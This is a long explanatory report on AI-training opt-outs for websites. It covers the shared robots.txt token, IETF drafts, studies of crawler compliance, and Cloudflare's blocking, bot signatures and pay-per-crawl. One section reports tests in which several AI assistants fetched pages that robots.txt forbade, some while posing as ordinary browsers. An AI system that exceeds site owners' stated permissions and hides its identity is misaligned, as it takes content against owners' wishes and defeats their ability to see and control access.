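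Google's condition makes the most difference to publishers. Google-Extended is a single switch for two uses, training future Gemini models and supplying web pages to Gemini when it answers a question. Google's John Mueller wrote that Google will treat a refusal through the shared token as a refusal of Google-Extended (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*). So if the blogger refuses training, Gemini will also stop citing her recipes and sending her readers. She can prevent this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but then she has apparently agreed to let Google train on the recipes too. Sasson notes that Google's documentation describes no way to refuse one use and keep the other.

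Her place in Google's search results stays the same either way. The AI summaries above those results have another control, in Google's Search Console, and using it doesn't affect training.

Microsoft will apply the shared token only to training. A separate preference on each page will control grounding, which is allowed unless the owner changes it. A third value for this preference, DisallowExtended, lets Microsoft use the page in its own products, such as Copilot, but not in the grounding service it sells to other businesses. The blogger could refuse training at Microsoft and still have Copilot cite her.

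A page can also carry its own training preference, which Microsoft lets override robots.txt. If a site's robots.txt disallows training but one page's header allows it, Microsoft can therefore train on that page. A company following the working group's attachment draft must not, because the draft applies the stricter preference.

Microsoft is also withdrawing an opt-out that websites already use. According to Website Planet, tagging a page NoArchive kept it out of Bing's chatbot and out of training for Microsoft's foundation models. A second tag, NoCache, was less restrictive. Both tags stop counting as training or grounding preferences on 1 March 2027. Sites that still use them on 15 December 2026 can set a temporary grounding preference, which will expire on 30 September 2027 (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*).

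Site owners who do nothing will lose the protection of the old tags. Those who adopt the new preferences too early can also lose it, because once Microsoft detects either preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old tags on every other page. Sasson advises converting all the tagged pages before setting any new preference. Microsoft honored the old tags voluntarily, so it could retire them with four months' notice, and any of the four companies could do the same to the new token.

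OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (2026) keeps the company's existing crawler controls but doesn't explain which instruction takes precedence if the shared token and a rule for GPTBot conflict. The word "foundational" in OpenAI's promise is also narrower than the draft's definition, which covers any change to the learned parameters of a generative model. That would include fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text. OpenAI has promised more details when it implements the signal.

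### Reasons and replies

The companies gave nearly the same reason for acting, that website owners shouldn't have to write separate instructions for every AI developer. Google also told Schwartz that it was responding to publishers, civil society groups and regulators. Mueller mentioned the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recognises robots.txt as a primary way to state machine-readable preferences. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), most of the largest American and European model developers have signed that code and so promised to obey such preferences. Companies that have made this promise have an obvious interest in the form these preferences take.

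Laurent Le Meur of EDRLab, Nate Hake, Alissa Cooper and Mark Nottingham had all replied to Kelley on the working group's list by 5 November. JF Farny then started two related discussions on the IETF list. The first was about how to distinguish between a site that has no preference, one that allows a use by default, and one that is in favour of it. The distinction matters for Kelley's draft because an Allow line counts as a preference in favour, while a file without the token expresses no preference and leaves each company to decide what the token's absence means.

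Farny also asked which party a reading of robots.txt binds, and for how long. With Common Crawl, for example, one organisation reads the blogger's refusal and another trains the model. If the refusal isn't passed on with the copy, the developer may never see it.

Geoffrey Bilder replied with a parody, *Bandits Hail Own Historic Pledge To Respect 'Keep Out' Signs On Barns* (Bilder, 2026), in which horse thieves agree to respect the signs on barns they have already robbed, provided the owners reword "Keep Out" as a preference. The agreement doesn't cover the stolen horses. Bilder is right that a new opt-out does little about pages companies have already copied, but it can still matter a great deal to a news publisher, whose most valuable pages may be the ones it hasn't written yet. His joke about rewording is fairer to Microsoft, which is asking site owners to replace their existing opt-outs,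 than to Google and OpenAI, which will keep obeying their older controls.

A refusal also has no effect on companies that made no promise, and Meta is not among the four that did. The site that published Sasson's article also reported that Meta's new commercial terms, in force from the same day, 30 October, allow it to crawl and train on the websites of businesses that use its products. As in the crawler game, companies that hold back give up pages that a rival can still train on. OpenAI ended its announcement by encouraging other providers to join.

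### Whether this counts as running code

Cooper, who chaired the IETF from 2017 to 2021 and now directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thinks the draft's lack of formal status may not matter. The IETF receives more than a thousand individual drafts each year, most without such backers. If the four largest search and AI providers read the token and website owners add it to their files, it may become the de facto standard whatever the working group decides.

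Robots.txt is a respectable precedent for this, since crawlers used it for 28 years before the IETF published a standard. Kelley's draft also takes its definition of training from AIPREF's vocabulary, which was shaped by nearly two years of argument in the group. The companies that have promised to support the token are the ones that will have to obey it, which was not the case with the W3C's Do Not Track specifications.

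But advertisers never kept the promise they made in February 2012, and the four companies have not yet kept theirs. They have implemented little so far, and on 28 November Phillips reported that the signal was still not fully live across the four. Microsoft has set the first firm date, 1 February 2027.

The four companies also chose which part of AIPREF's work to adopt first, and Cooper regrets that they left out search. The group has mostly settled on a provisional definition of search. Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the whole web search market, could have made it easy for any website to declare that it allows search but not AI training. Instead, owners who refuse training have to trust each company's assurance that their search listings won't suffer.

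An owner also can't use the token to refuse grounding across all four companies, although Cooper thinks the industry's attention has moved from training to what models do with pages after training. The group is still arguing over AI Use, the category that would cover grounding. Leaving out the hardest part was a sensible way to ship something. It also gives AI developers credit for an opt-out while the use that many publishers now care about most remains unsettled, and leaves developers with less reason to hurry the rest of the talks.

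On syntax, the companies are doing roughly what the IETF hopes implementers will do. They found that some crawlers can't read a new kind of line, which is an obstacle to deployment, and proposed a way around it. The working group can adopt the token, merge it into the attachment draft or reject it. Under Resnick's test, the backing of four very large companies wouldn't settle that choice.

As in the earlier coordination game, though, the group will have less freedom to choose as websites add the token. If it chooses Content-Usage in 2027, owners who have already written a `__usage_ai-training` group will have to add a second statement or hope that companies keep reading the first. Mueller wrote that Google will keep refining the proposal through the working group, but a few implementers have already decided the scope of the preference that websites can express to all of them at once.

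In the compliance condition, the token lowers C, the cost of obeying, because the software already exists. A public promise probably also raises R, since a company that breaks it will look worse than one that never made it. The token does not change p, the chance of detection. Phillips cites RFC 9969, the report of an Internet Architecture Board workshop on AI opt-outs, which noted that nobody had a way to monitor whether companies comply.

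### San Francisco and the antitrust notice

The IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, two weeks after the announcements, with AIPREF sessions on the schedule. The meeting doesn't appear to have changed the draft's status. Eight days after it ended, Phillips still described the draft as an individual submission without the status of a standard.

On 25 November the chairs sent the list a notice about competition law, which among other things restricts what rival companies may agree with each other. Standards bodies must be careful about this because competitors meet there to decide how their products will work. In *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* (Nottingham, 2026), the chairs wrote that participants had "increasingly raised questions about antitrust law" and referred them to RFC 9680, the IETF's antitrust guidelines, under which anyone with a concern should contact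 the IETF's legal counsel. The notice doesn't mention Kelley's draft or the four companies, so it is no evidence that the October announcements prompted it.

Participants may still state briefly that their employer's antitrust rules keep them out of a discussion. But the chairs will treat sustained antitrust arguments as disruptive and respond with the IETF's moderation procedures. The chairs also ruled out "alleging anticompetitive behaviour, or debating market structure", because neither they nor the participants are equipped to judge legal claims.

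The chairs have a point, since a working group of engineers can't decide whether a company is abusing its position. But the publishers' main worry, that refusing AI answers could cost them their search listings, is serious because so few companies run search engines. Publishers can still ask the group for a search category and argue over its wording. They'll have to go elsewhere, such as to a competition authority, to argue at length that Google's market power is why they need one.

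## Measuring whether crawlers obey robots.txt

The shared training token is too new for anyone to have measured compliance with it. The evidence comes from robots.txt rules that name individual crawlers. Outsiders can check compliance with some of these rules because a web server records every request along with the name the visitor gives. Estimates from these logs of how often AI crawlers break the rules vary widely, partly because they cover different crawlers and use different counting methods.

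### How many websites restrict AI crawlers

OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, and many large websites soon disallowed it in their robots.txt files. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tracked these files on 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. The share that disallowed at least one AI crawler from the whole site jumped in late 2023 and then rose slowly, to 12 to 14 percent of the 2,551 largest sites and 8 to 10 percent of the rest. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found higher rates among reputable news sites, where the share with such a rule rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it was 9.1 percent.

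Between August 2023 and October 2024, however, 484 of the popular sites removed their rules against GPTBot. Many of them belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith.

Current figures depend mostly on whose websites each study counts. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* covers news publishers, for whom IPTC writes technical standards. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers the landing pages of popular sites, and SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) reports results from a scan by the network company Cloudflare. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, by Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), samples startups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Their company sells measurements of how visible a business is in AI answers. All four counts include GPTBot, but they define a block slightly differently.

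| Sample | Date | Share that disallow GPTBot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 news publishers | 2026 | About 38% | IPTC |
| 4,261 robots.txt files | 5 October 2026 | 12.8% | SEOmator |
| 11,100 landing pages | 2026 | 8.4% | Zyte |
| 569 startup websites | 7 October 2026 | 1.9% | Mehri and colleagues |

News publishers make their money from their articles, while a startup's website is mostly marketing and is meant to be found. A robots.txt file can also name a crawler without blocking it. Of the startup files, 98 name GPTBot but only 11 block it.

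Zyte also reports a much higher figure, that nearly four in ten sites effectively block AI crawlers. This includes the 27.2 percent of sites that Zyte counts as blocking every bot with a general rule. That count is hard to believe, because Zyte found a blanket ban on only 1.4 percent of sites in the same dataset, and Liu and colleagues found one on fewer than 2 percent of theirs. Most of the general rules probably cover a few paths, such as login pages.

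A site owner who hasn't set a rule against AI crawlers may still object to them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of those artists said they would be likely to use it, even though 77 percent of them doubted that AI companies would respect it. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and social media groups, and more than half already used Glaze, a tool for protecting images from AI that two of the researchers helped create. The respondents were probably more worried about AI than most artists.

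Even the artists who knew about robots.txt often couldn't use it. Of 38 who had heard of it and ran their own websites, 27 had never used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine had no control over the file. Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of them built with one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace offered a single switch to disallow AI crawlers, which 49 of its 293 artists had turned on. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, offered no control over robots.txt.

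Publishers who do understand the file may hesitate to bar AI crawlers because they could lose traffic. According to PPC Land (2026), researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who barred AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. If the rules caused that loss, at least some AI companies must have been obeying them.

### Stricter rules, lower compliance

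Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 40 days of logs from 36 university websites, covering 130 self-identified bots. They also ran an experiment on one of the sites, replacing its robots.txt with successively stricter versions. One version specified a delay between requests, another allowed access to only part of the site, and the strictest disallowed all access.

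For each version, Kim and colleagues calculated a compliance ratio, the share of a bot's requests that followed the rule. A request complied with the pause rule if it came long enough after the bot's previous one, and with the partial restriction if it was for a permitted page. Under the full ban, a bot may fetch only robots.txt itself. A bot that fetches only that file therefore scores 100 percent, while one that fetches it once and then fetches nine pages scores 10 percent.

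Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. That fits the compliance condition, since a bot can wait between requests and still get every page, but gets none if it obeys a full ban. Compliance also varied by type of bot, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues describe AI bots' compliance as moderate. All the ratios come from a single website, so bot types could easily rank differently on a news site or a shop.

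Kim and colleagues measure checking and complying separately. Checking is how often a crawler fetches robots.txt again, while complying depends on which pages it requests and how fast. This is how AI search crawlers, which build the indexes that chatbots search, can appear in the abstract among the bots that rarely check robots.txt and still comply fairly well in the results. A crawler that requests one page an hour will meet a required delay of a few seconds between requests even if it has never read the file. Another may have read the file weeks ago and still be following it correctly.

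A crawler that keeps its copy of robots.txt far longer than the 24-hour limit in RFC 9309 can go on fetching pages for weeks after the site owner has barred it. Its operator may not know that it is breaking a rule.

### Crawlers that promise to comply

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites. The robots.txt file on one disallowed all crawlers, and the file on the other disallowed the AI crawlers by name. From September 2024 to March 2025 they recorded which crawlers visited, identifying them by name and, where possible, by network address.

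Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot and Amazon's crawler. Bytespider, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, visited once without reading the file. Nobody on the team had triggered this visit, and they couldn't explain it.

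Public promises were a fairly good guide to behaviour. Liu and colleagues found public promises to follow robots.txt for eleven of the crawlers on their list. Seven of these visited the test sites, and all of them followed robots.txt except on one visit by ChatGPT-User. The other four, including PerplexityBot, never visited, so the experiment couldn't test their promises. Liu and colleagues found no such promise for Bytespider. The promises may not have caused the good behaviour, because a company that already plans to comply loses nothing by saying so.

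The test sites held only basic text, images and links, which no AI company would have much wanted. The experiment is good evidence that the large developers' crawlers read robots.txt and can obey it, but weaker evidence that the developers would obey it if it blocked pages they badly wanted.

In November 2024 the team also asked AI assistants to visit the two sites. The fetchers that OpenAI and Meta run for their own assistants obeyed robots.txt. But ChatGPT also offers apps by outside developers, and many of these fetch pages through crawlers that OpenAI doesn't run. The team identified 23 such crawlers from a list of the 5,000 most popular apps. One obeyed the file, one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, one usually skipped it, and 20 never requested it. OpenAI's promise therefore wouldn't have protected a blogger from most of these crawlers.

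### Twelve assistants and two secret pages

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a test that could also catch disguised visitors. The testers assigned each of twelve assistants two secret web addresses that no page linked to, one allowed by the site's robots.txt and one disallowed. They pasted each address into the assistant's chat and asked for a summary and a reference number printed on the page. Since nobody else knew the addresses, any request for them had to come from that assistant, and a correct number proved that it had read the page.

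ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity left the disallowed page alone. The other nine fetched it, including Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek.

Most of the nine would have gone unnoticed in an ordinary log. Copilot's request came through Diffbot, a scraping company, and looked like a person using Chrome. One question to Grok produced visits from 17 network addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Chile, all falsely labeled as coming from a browser on a Mac. Requests from Kimi, a Chinese assistant, were also labeled as coming from a browser, in one case on a version of Windows that doesn't exist. Mistral's assistant used its real name but still fetched the page, so a crawler that identifies itself accurately won't necessarily comply.

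This was one round of manual tests on one website, and the companies may have changed their systems since. Meta's assistant obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it but not in these tests, where it used a different crawler name. Meta may have replaced the crawler in between.

### TollBit's figures

TollBit publishes the most widely quoted figures. It sells publishers a paywall that charges AI bots for access, so it benefits when publishers conclude that robots.txt doesn't work. Its logs are still useful because they come from thousands of working websites with content that AI companies want.

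According to TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), 13.26 percent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, the share was 30 percent overall and 42 percent for ChatGPT-User, according to TollBit figures cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that about 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached disallowed pages in the first half of 2026. This figure covers only one region and leaves out training crawlers, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved since the earlier 30 percent figure.

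The mix of publishers sampled also matters. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* describes a 2026 sample of 3,906 publishers, of which 456 were European. TollBit found that bots ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as the median North American site's, and scraped the European site four times as much. A year earlier, TollBit had found that European sites received 27 percent fewer AI requests than American ones. Scrapers may have changed their habits that much in a year, but the mix of TollBit's customers may also have changed. Neither Cloudflare nor the security company DataDome sees the same regional gap in scraping.

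### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from fetches made for a user. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the crawler's operator has promised. OpenAI now states in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page. PPC Land dates the change to 9 December 2025, when OpenAI removed its language about compliance. Perplexity takes the same view of its fetcher, and Google documents that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic promises that all three of its crawlers obey robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

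When ChatGPT-User opens a page that robots.txt disallows, TollBit records a breach, while OpenAI can reply that it broke no promise. AIPREF's draft leaves the same question unsettled for pages that a user requests by address. ChatGPT and Perplexity both obeyed robots.txt in Search Engine World's test, even though their documentation doesn't commit them to doing so, but TollBit's logs suggest that ChatGPT-User does not obey it consistently.

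Fetches for users are also a growing part of the traffic. Digiday reports TollBit figures showing that training crawls fell by about 15 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches for users rose by about 33 percent. If fetchers for users obey less often than training crawlers, average compliance falls even if no crawler changes its behavior. Training crawlers still made up 67.5 percent of AI traffic, according to figures from the security company HUMAN reported by Fortune (2026).

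A crawler posing as a browser drops out of most counts, so compliance looks better than it is. Other bots can also call themselves GPTBot, and OpenAI then gets the blame. Kim and colleagues found signs of such impostors in their logs. A site owner can detect them by checking IP addresses against the list OpenAI publishes for its crawlers. Anthropic publishes no such list, so bots impersonating its crawlers are harder to rule out.

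Even when researchers identify every crawler correctly, they can calculate very different compliance rates from the same log. Suppose a website bars all AI crawlers from its archive, and four of them visit in one day.

| Crawler | Total requests | Requests for archive pages |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 900 | 0 |
| Beta | 60 | 0 |
| Gamma | 30 | 30 |
| Delta | 10 | 10 |

Compliance was 96 percent by request, since 960 of the 1,000 requests respected the rule, but only 50 percent by crawler, since two of the four crawlers respected it. If Delta had posed as a browser, the owner would not have counted it as a crawler and would have calculated 97 percent and 67 percent, even though the crawlers would have taken just as many pages.

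TollBit's percentages for 2024 and 2025 are shares of requests, like the 96 percent figure. Liu and colleagues and Search Engine World counted crawlers and assistants, as the 50 percent figure does, so an obscure app has the same weight as GPTBot. Search Engine Journal also reports a count by website. Among European sites whose robots.txt named ChatGPT-User, almost half recorded it opening a barred page at least once, and the shares for Bytespider and YouBot were similar.

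The share of requests that bypass robots.txt can also rise without any change in how crawlers behave. Imagine a crawler that ignores robots.txt and visits ten websites equally often. If one of the ten bars it, 10 percent of its requests are bypasses. If two more add the same rule, the rate rises to 30 percent. TollBit's publishers were adding rules during this period, and by June 2025, 73 percent of one group of them barred GPTBot. Some of the rise from 3.3 to 30 percent may therefore reflect the new rules.

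The same calculation makes new crawlers look more compliant than they may be because, as PPC Land points out, a crawler that no site has named can't break a rule against it. Only 9 percent of European sites in TollBit's data bar Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America, so a low count of bypasses in Europe would be weak evidence of how that crawler behaves. A fairer rate would count only requests to websites that had barred the crawler at least a day earlier, so that it had time to read the rule.

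### What server logs cannot show

A log records that a crawler fetched a page, but not what its operator did with the page next. OpenAI says that when a website allows both its search crawler and its training crawler, it may use a single crawl for both purposes. The log then shows only one visit. Liu and colleagues point out that a company may promise not to train directly on pages it fetches to answer a question, but if it trains on its users' conversations, text from those pages can still enter the training data. A website's owner can't check whether either has happened.

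Companies can also answer many questions from one fetch. TollBit tested this with a web page showing a code that changed every second, so the code in an assistant's answer showed when the assistant had read the page. ChatGPT reused a stored copy for about 30 minutes, even for a different user. Gemini reused one for about 15 minutes, but only for the same user. Claude was still using its first copy when the test ended after 16 days. In each case the website received no new request, so publishers who count fetches will underestimate how often AI systems use their work. Fetch counts are also weak evidence of whether a company has stopped using a page after its owner withdraws permission.

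Attempts to crawl barred pages are also easy to confuse with successes. Servers refused 23.8 percent of crawler requests outright in September 2026, according to SEOmator. TollBit counts any request for a barred page as a bypass, apparently even if the crawler received no content.

Despite these gaps, crawling is easier to check than most of what AI companies promise, because the website keeps its own record of each visit. For example, outsiders have no such record of which safety tests a developer ran before releasing a model.

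That advantage disappears when an AI company gets the page from someone else. TollBit (2026) lists businesses that scrape websites for paying customers, many of which do not follow robots.txt by default. If one of them poses as an ordinary reader, copies a newspaper's archive and sells it to an AI developer, the visits look like a reader's in the newspaper's log. The developer's own crawler may never have visited the site, and all of these studies would count it as fully compliant.

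## Blocking, bot identification and payment

A website's owner can learn from the logs that a crawler ignored robots.txt, but only after the crawler has taken the pages. Many owners therefore use a content delivery network, whose servers sit between a website and its visitors, to block unwanted crawlers before they receive any pages. Cloudflare, which runs one of these networks, says more than 20 percent of web domains use it. It can therefore threaten a crawler's operator with a much larger loss of access than any single publisher could.

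### What happens to a request

Suppose the food blogger puts her site behind Cloudflare. A crawler requesting her plum cake recipe now reaches one of Cloudflare's servers before it reaches hers. Cloudflare identifies the bot and looks up what it does. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement, describes three kinds of bot behaviour that every customer can control. Search bots build an index for answering questions later, agents fetch pages for a person who is usually waiting, and training bots collect material for a model. Some bots do more than one of these. Cloudflare then applies the blogger's settings and passes the request on, refuses it, or answers with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.

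The penalties in the compliance condition apply after a breach, but refusing to serve a page prevents the breach, so the crawler gains nothing by ignoring the request. Cloudflare's network also increases A, the access a company stands to lose. If the blogger alone shuts out an AI company, the company loses access to one collection of recipes. If Cloudflare withdraws a bot's "Verified" status, the bot may lose access to sites across the network, which Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare did this to Perplexity in 2025, after reporting that the company fetched pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler.

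Cloudflare's tools also raise p, the chance of detection. Its *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* describes a dashboard that shows site owners which crawlers requested disallowed pages, which rules they broke and how many times. Owners can then decide whether to block them.

### Proving which bot is asking

None of this works if the network mistakes one bot for another. The name a crawler gives is text that its operator chooses, so anyone can copy it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why the usual alternatives are also weak. Many bots run on rented cloud servers, so a network address may reveal more about the cloud provider than about the bot's operator. A crawler could share a password with each website, but arranging one with every site is impractical, and the passwords become less secure as more sites hold them.

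Their draft comes from the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group and uses digital signatures instead. The company behind ExampleBot creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. Each time ExampleBot requests a page, it uses the private key to sign part of the request, including at least the site's name or the page's full address, and adds a header with the public key's location. The blogger's server, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature, which only someone with the private key could have produced.

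A valid signature proves only that whoever signed the request holds a key published at that address, not that the bot is harmless or that its operator will keep a promise about training. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. Meunier and Major say the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". The protocol would still help with the impostors that Kim and colleagues found in their logs. If OpenAI signed every GPTBot request, a website could safely turn away any unsigned visitor calling itself GPTBot.

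The group's charter set April 2026 as the deadline for sending its main specifications to the steering group, but the group adopted this draft only on 1 September 2026 and had not sent it on by then. A lack of working code doesn't explain the delay, because IETF slides presented before the adoption list public implementations in five programming languages. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, describes another implementation, which revealed that one of the draft's printed examples omits quotation marks without which the signature doesn't verify. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which checks bots, and Major works at Google, which runs them, so both kinds of company are helping to write the text.

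### Content Signals

Cloudflare also has its own way of stating preferences, called Content Signals. Customers who let Cloudflare manage their robots.txt now get these lines:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
Allow: /
```

The blogger's file would then allow search and refuse training. It omits `ai-input`, the signal that covers grounding, so it sets no specific preference for grounding. Search Engine World's *Cloudflare Enters the Robots.txt Fray with a "Content Signals Policy"* summarizes a comment that Cloudflare recommends adding, under which anyone who accesses the site agrees to the signals. The comment is for human readers, since crawlers skip comments.

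*Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025) proposed the three categories to AIPREF in October 2025, two months after the group's chairs had removed AI Use from its own draft. The proposal expired in April 2026. Version 08 of the group's draft has since returned to much the same three.

Cloudflare added the `use` value in July 2026. A site can choose `immediate`, which lets a bot interact with a page but keep nothing; `reference`, which lets it index, excerpt and link; or `full`, which lets it summarise and reproduce. Cloudflare set `use=reference` for every customer who already had a managed robots.txt file. Those customers had agreed to a file that allowed search and refused training, but most had probably never considered the new options. A crawler that reads the setting can't tell whether the site's owner chose it, just as websites couldn't tell whether an Internet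 Explorer user had chosen Do Not Track or left it on by default.

### The default that changed twice

In July 2025 Cloudflare started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. A year later it announced a more detailed default, effective 15 September 2026. For domains joining from then on, it would block training bots and agents on pages with ads but allow search bots. It would also judge a bot with several purposes by the strictest rule that applied. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, so a site that blocked training would have blocked Googlebot as well. Cloudflare told Engadget that it hoped the defaults would encourage these companies to separate their crawlers (*Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*).

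Cloudflare revised the plan before it took effect, although some accounts, including Chowdhury's, still describe the July version. Under the August revision, which Lee set out in *Say it once*, Cloudflare asks new customers whether they earn money from ads on the domain. If they say yes, it sets training to "Disallow". Other new customers start with no restrictions.

"Disallow" is also milder than a block. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) lists the four training settings Cloudflare has offered since 15 September.

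| Setting | Crawlers used only for training, such as OpenAI's | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Cloudflare admits them | Cloudflare admits them |
| Disallow AI Training | Cloudflare refuses them | Cloudflare admits them and asks them in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Cloudflare refuses them on those pages | Cloudflare refuses them on those pages |
| Block | Cloudflare refuses them | Cloudflare refuses them, for search too |

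According to Rijo, 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and less than 1 percent block search. The first figure is higher than most of the robots.txt counts for GPTBot, perhaps because changing a setting is easier than editing a file. Some site owners may also have kept a default, so 17 percent is an uncertain measure of how many object to training.

The second figure probably explains why Cloudflare retreated. Hardly any site can do without Google, so few customers would have kept a setting that removed them from its search results. The companies that followed Cloudflare's advice to separate their crawlers now face a technical barrier to training, while the three that combined them face only a request not to train.

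Cloudflare did attach conditions to this. Lee writes that a bot used for both search and training must respect a no-training preference in robots.txt, and its operator must let sites opt out of AI summaries. The operator must also report which pages it made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's search results. Cloudflare calls the crawlers it admits on these terms "Accountable". But Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Bing's support for the robots.txt preference was still pending on the day the setting went live. Cloudflare therefore seems to have relied on a promise of future support when it admitted Bingbot.

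### Charging for access

Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, in private beta since July 2025, lets a site owner allow, charge or block each identified AI crawler. A crawler that has to pay gets an HTTP 402 reply with a price, and Cloudflare handles the payment.

Selling permission lowers a company's cost of obeying. If permission isn't for sale, a company that respects a refusal gives up V, the whole value of the forbidden use. If it can buy permission at a price q, it gives up only the smaller of V and q. In the earlier example, the use was worth 8, the software cost 2 and getting caught cost 40, so obeying was worthwhile only if the chance of detection was above 0.25. At a price of 3, obeying costs 5 instead of 10, so a chance above 0.125 is enough.

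Small sites wouldn't earn much this way. At Chowdhury's sample price for training, $0.002 a request, the blogger would make one dollar each time a company copied 500 recipes. Charging per request also misses much of the value, because an assistant can answer many questions from one stored copy. In July 2026 Cloudflare began turning pay-per-crawl into a scheme that pays publishers when their content appears in an answer, starting with an experiment involving Ceramic.ai and You.com. On the same day it opened a waiting list for a broader service. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) says the service will let customers charge for any web page, dataset or software tool behind Cloudflare, with payment in stablecoins, digital currencies whose value follows that of an ordinary currency.

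Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, doesn't depend on one network. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms, such as attribution, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI answer uses the page. To collect a fee, the site still needs a developer willing to pay, a network that blocks those who won't, or legal action.

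### Who gets shut out

In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) argues for open access on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. She calls the ability to collect public information with automated tools a central benefit of a free and open internet. Crawling and scraping help people find, preserve and analyse what is online, and journalists, researchers and watchdog groups use them to report the news and uncover security flaws.

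It is easy to block these users by accident. Chowdhury cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 domains whose text went into AI training sets. They warned that publishers reacting to commercial crawlers were also blocking archives and researchers, because robots.txt has no way to separate crawlers by purpose. Cloudflare's newer classification isn't much help, because its eleven kinds of bot behaviour include checking ads and auditing sites for search rankings, but not archiving or academic research. Lee and Becker also write that a bot that reproduces pages in full can't be Verified. Read literally, that rule excludes web archives, which exist to reproduce pages, though Cloudflare may make exceptions.

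It is less clear that the IETF is to blame. AIPREF's charter rules out enforcement, and Meunier and Major let each site decide how to treat unsigned requests. Still, once websites can easily recognise the bots they approve of, they can block all the others. The EFF has reason to worry that sites will use the standard this way, even if the text doesn't require it.

Publishers reply that open access worked when crawlers sent readers back. When Cloudflare introduced its 2025 default, Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, called it "a critical step toward creating a fair value exchange on the Internet". Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare wades into the battle over AI consent and compensation* reports that many publishers have seen visits from search and AI services fall while bot traffic rises. Chowdhury reports that, by Cloudflare's count, Google's crawlers fetched about five pages in mid-2026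 for every visitor Google sent to a site. OpenAI's fetched several hundred, and Anthropic's just under 2,000, down from 38,000 a year earlier. He adds that visits from phone apps often go uncounted, which can inflate the ratios for AI companies, and that Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells a solution to the problem it measures.

The publishers' argument is strong against companies that copy pages to build a competing product, but it doesn't apply to a security researcher, who wouldn't send publishers readers in any case.

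### One company's settings

Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that Cloudflare's Bot Preference Sync can't express a policy for an individual crawler. The feature, which is on by default for new customers, writes a site's robots.txt from three settings that cover search, agents and training. A newspaper that had sold training rights to OpenAI alone would want to admit GPTBot and refuse every other training bot. Lee answers that such a customer can turn the feature off and write the file by hand. For everyone else, the feature removes the chore of listing new crawlers, because Cloudflare updates the names itself.

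Cloudflare's power over newcomers is a harder objection to answer. It blocks unverified bots by default, so a new search engine needs one company's approval to reach a large part of the web. Lee and Becker say operators need only represent themselves honestly and not abuse their access. They also admit that incumbents with combined crawlers have an unfair advantage, and that this tempts newer companies to be evasive. Since September, Cloudflare's "Disallow" setting has preserved part of that advantage.

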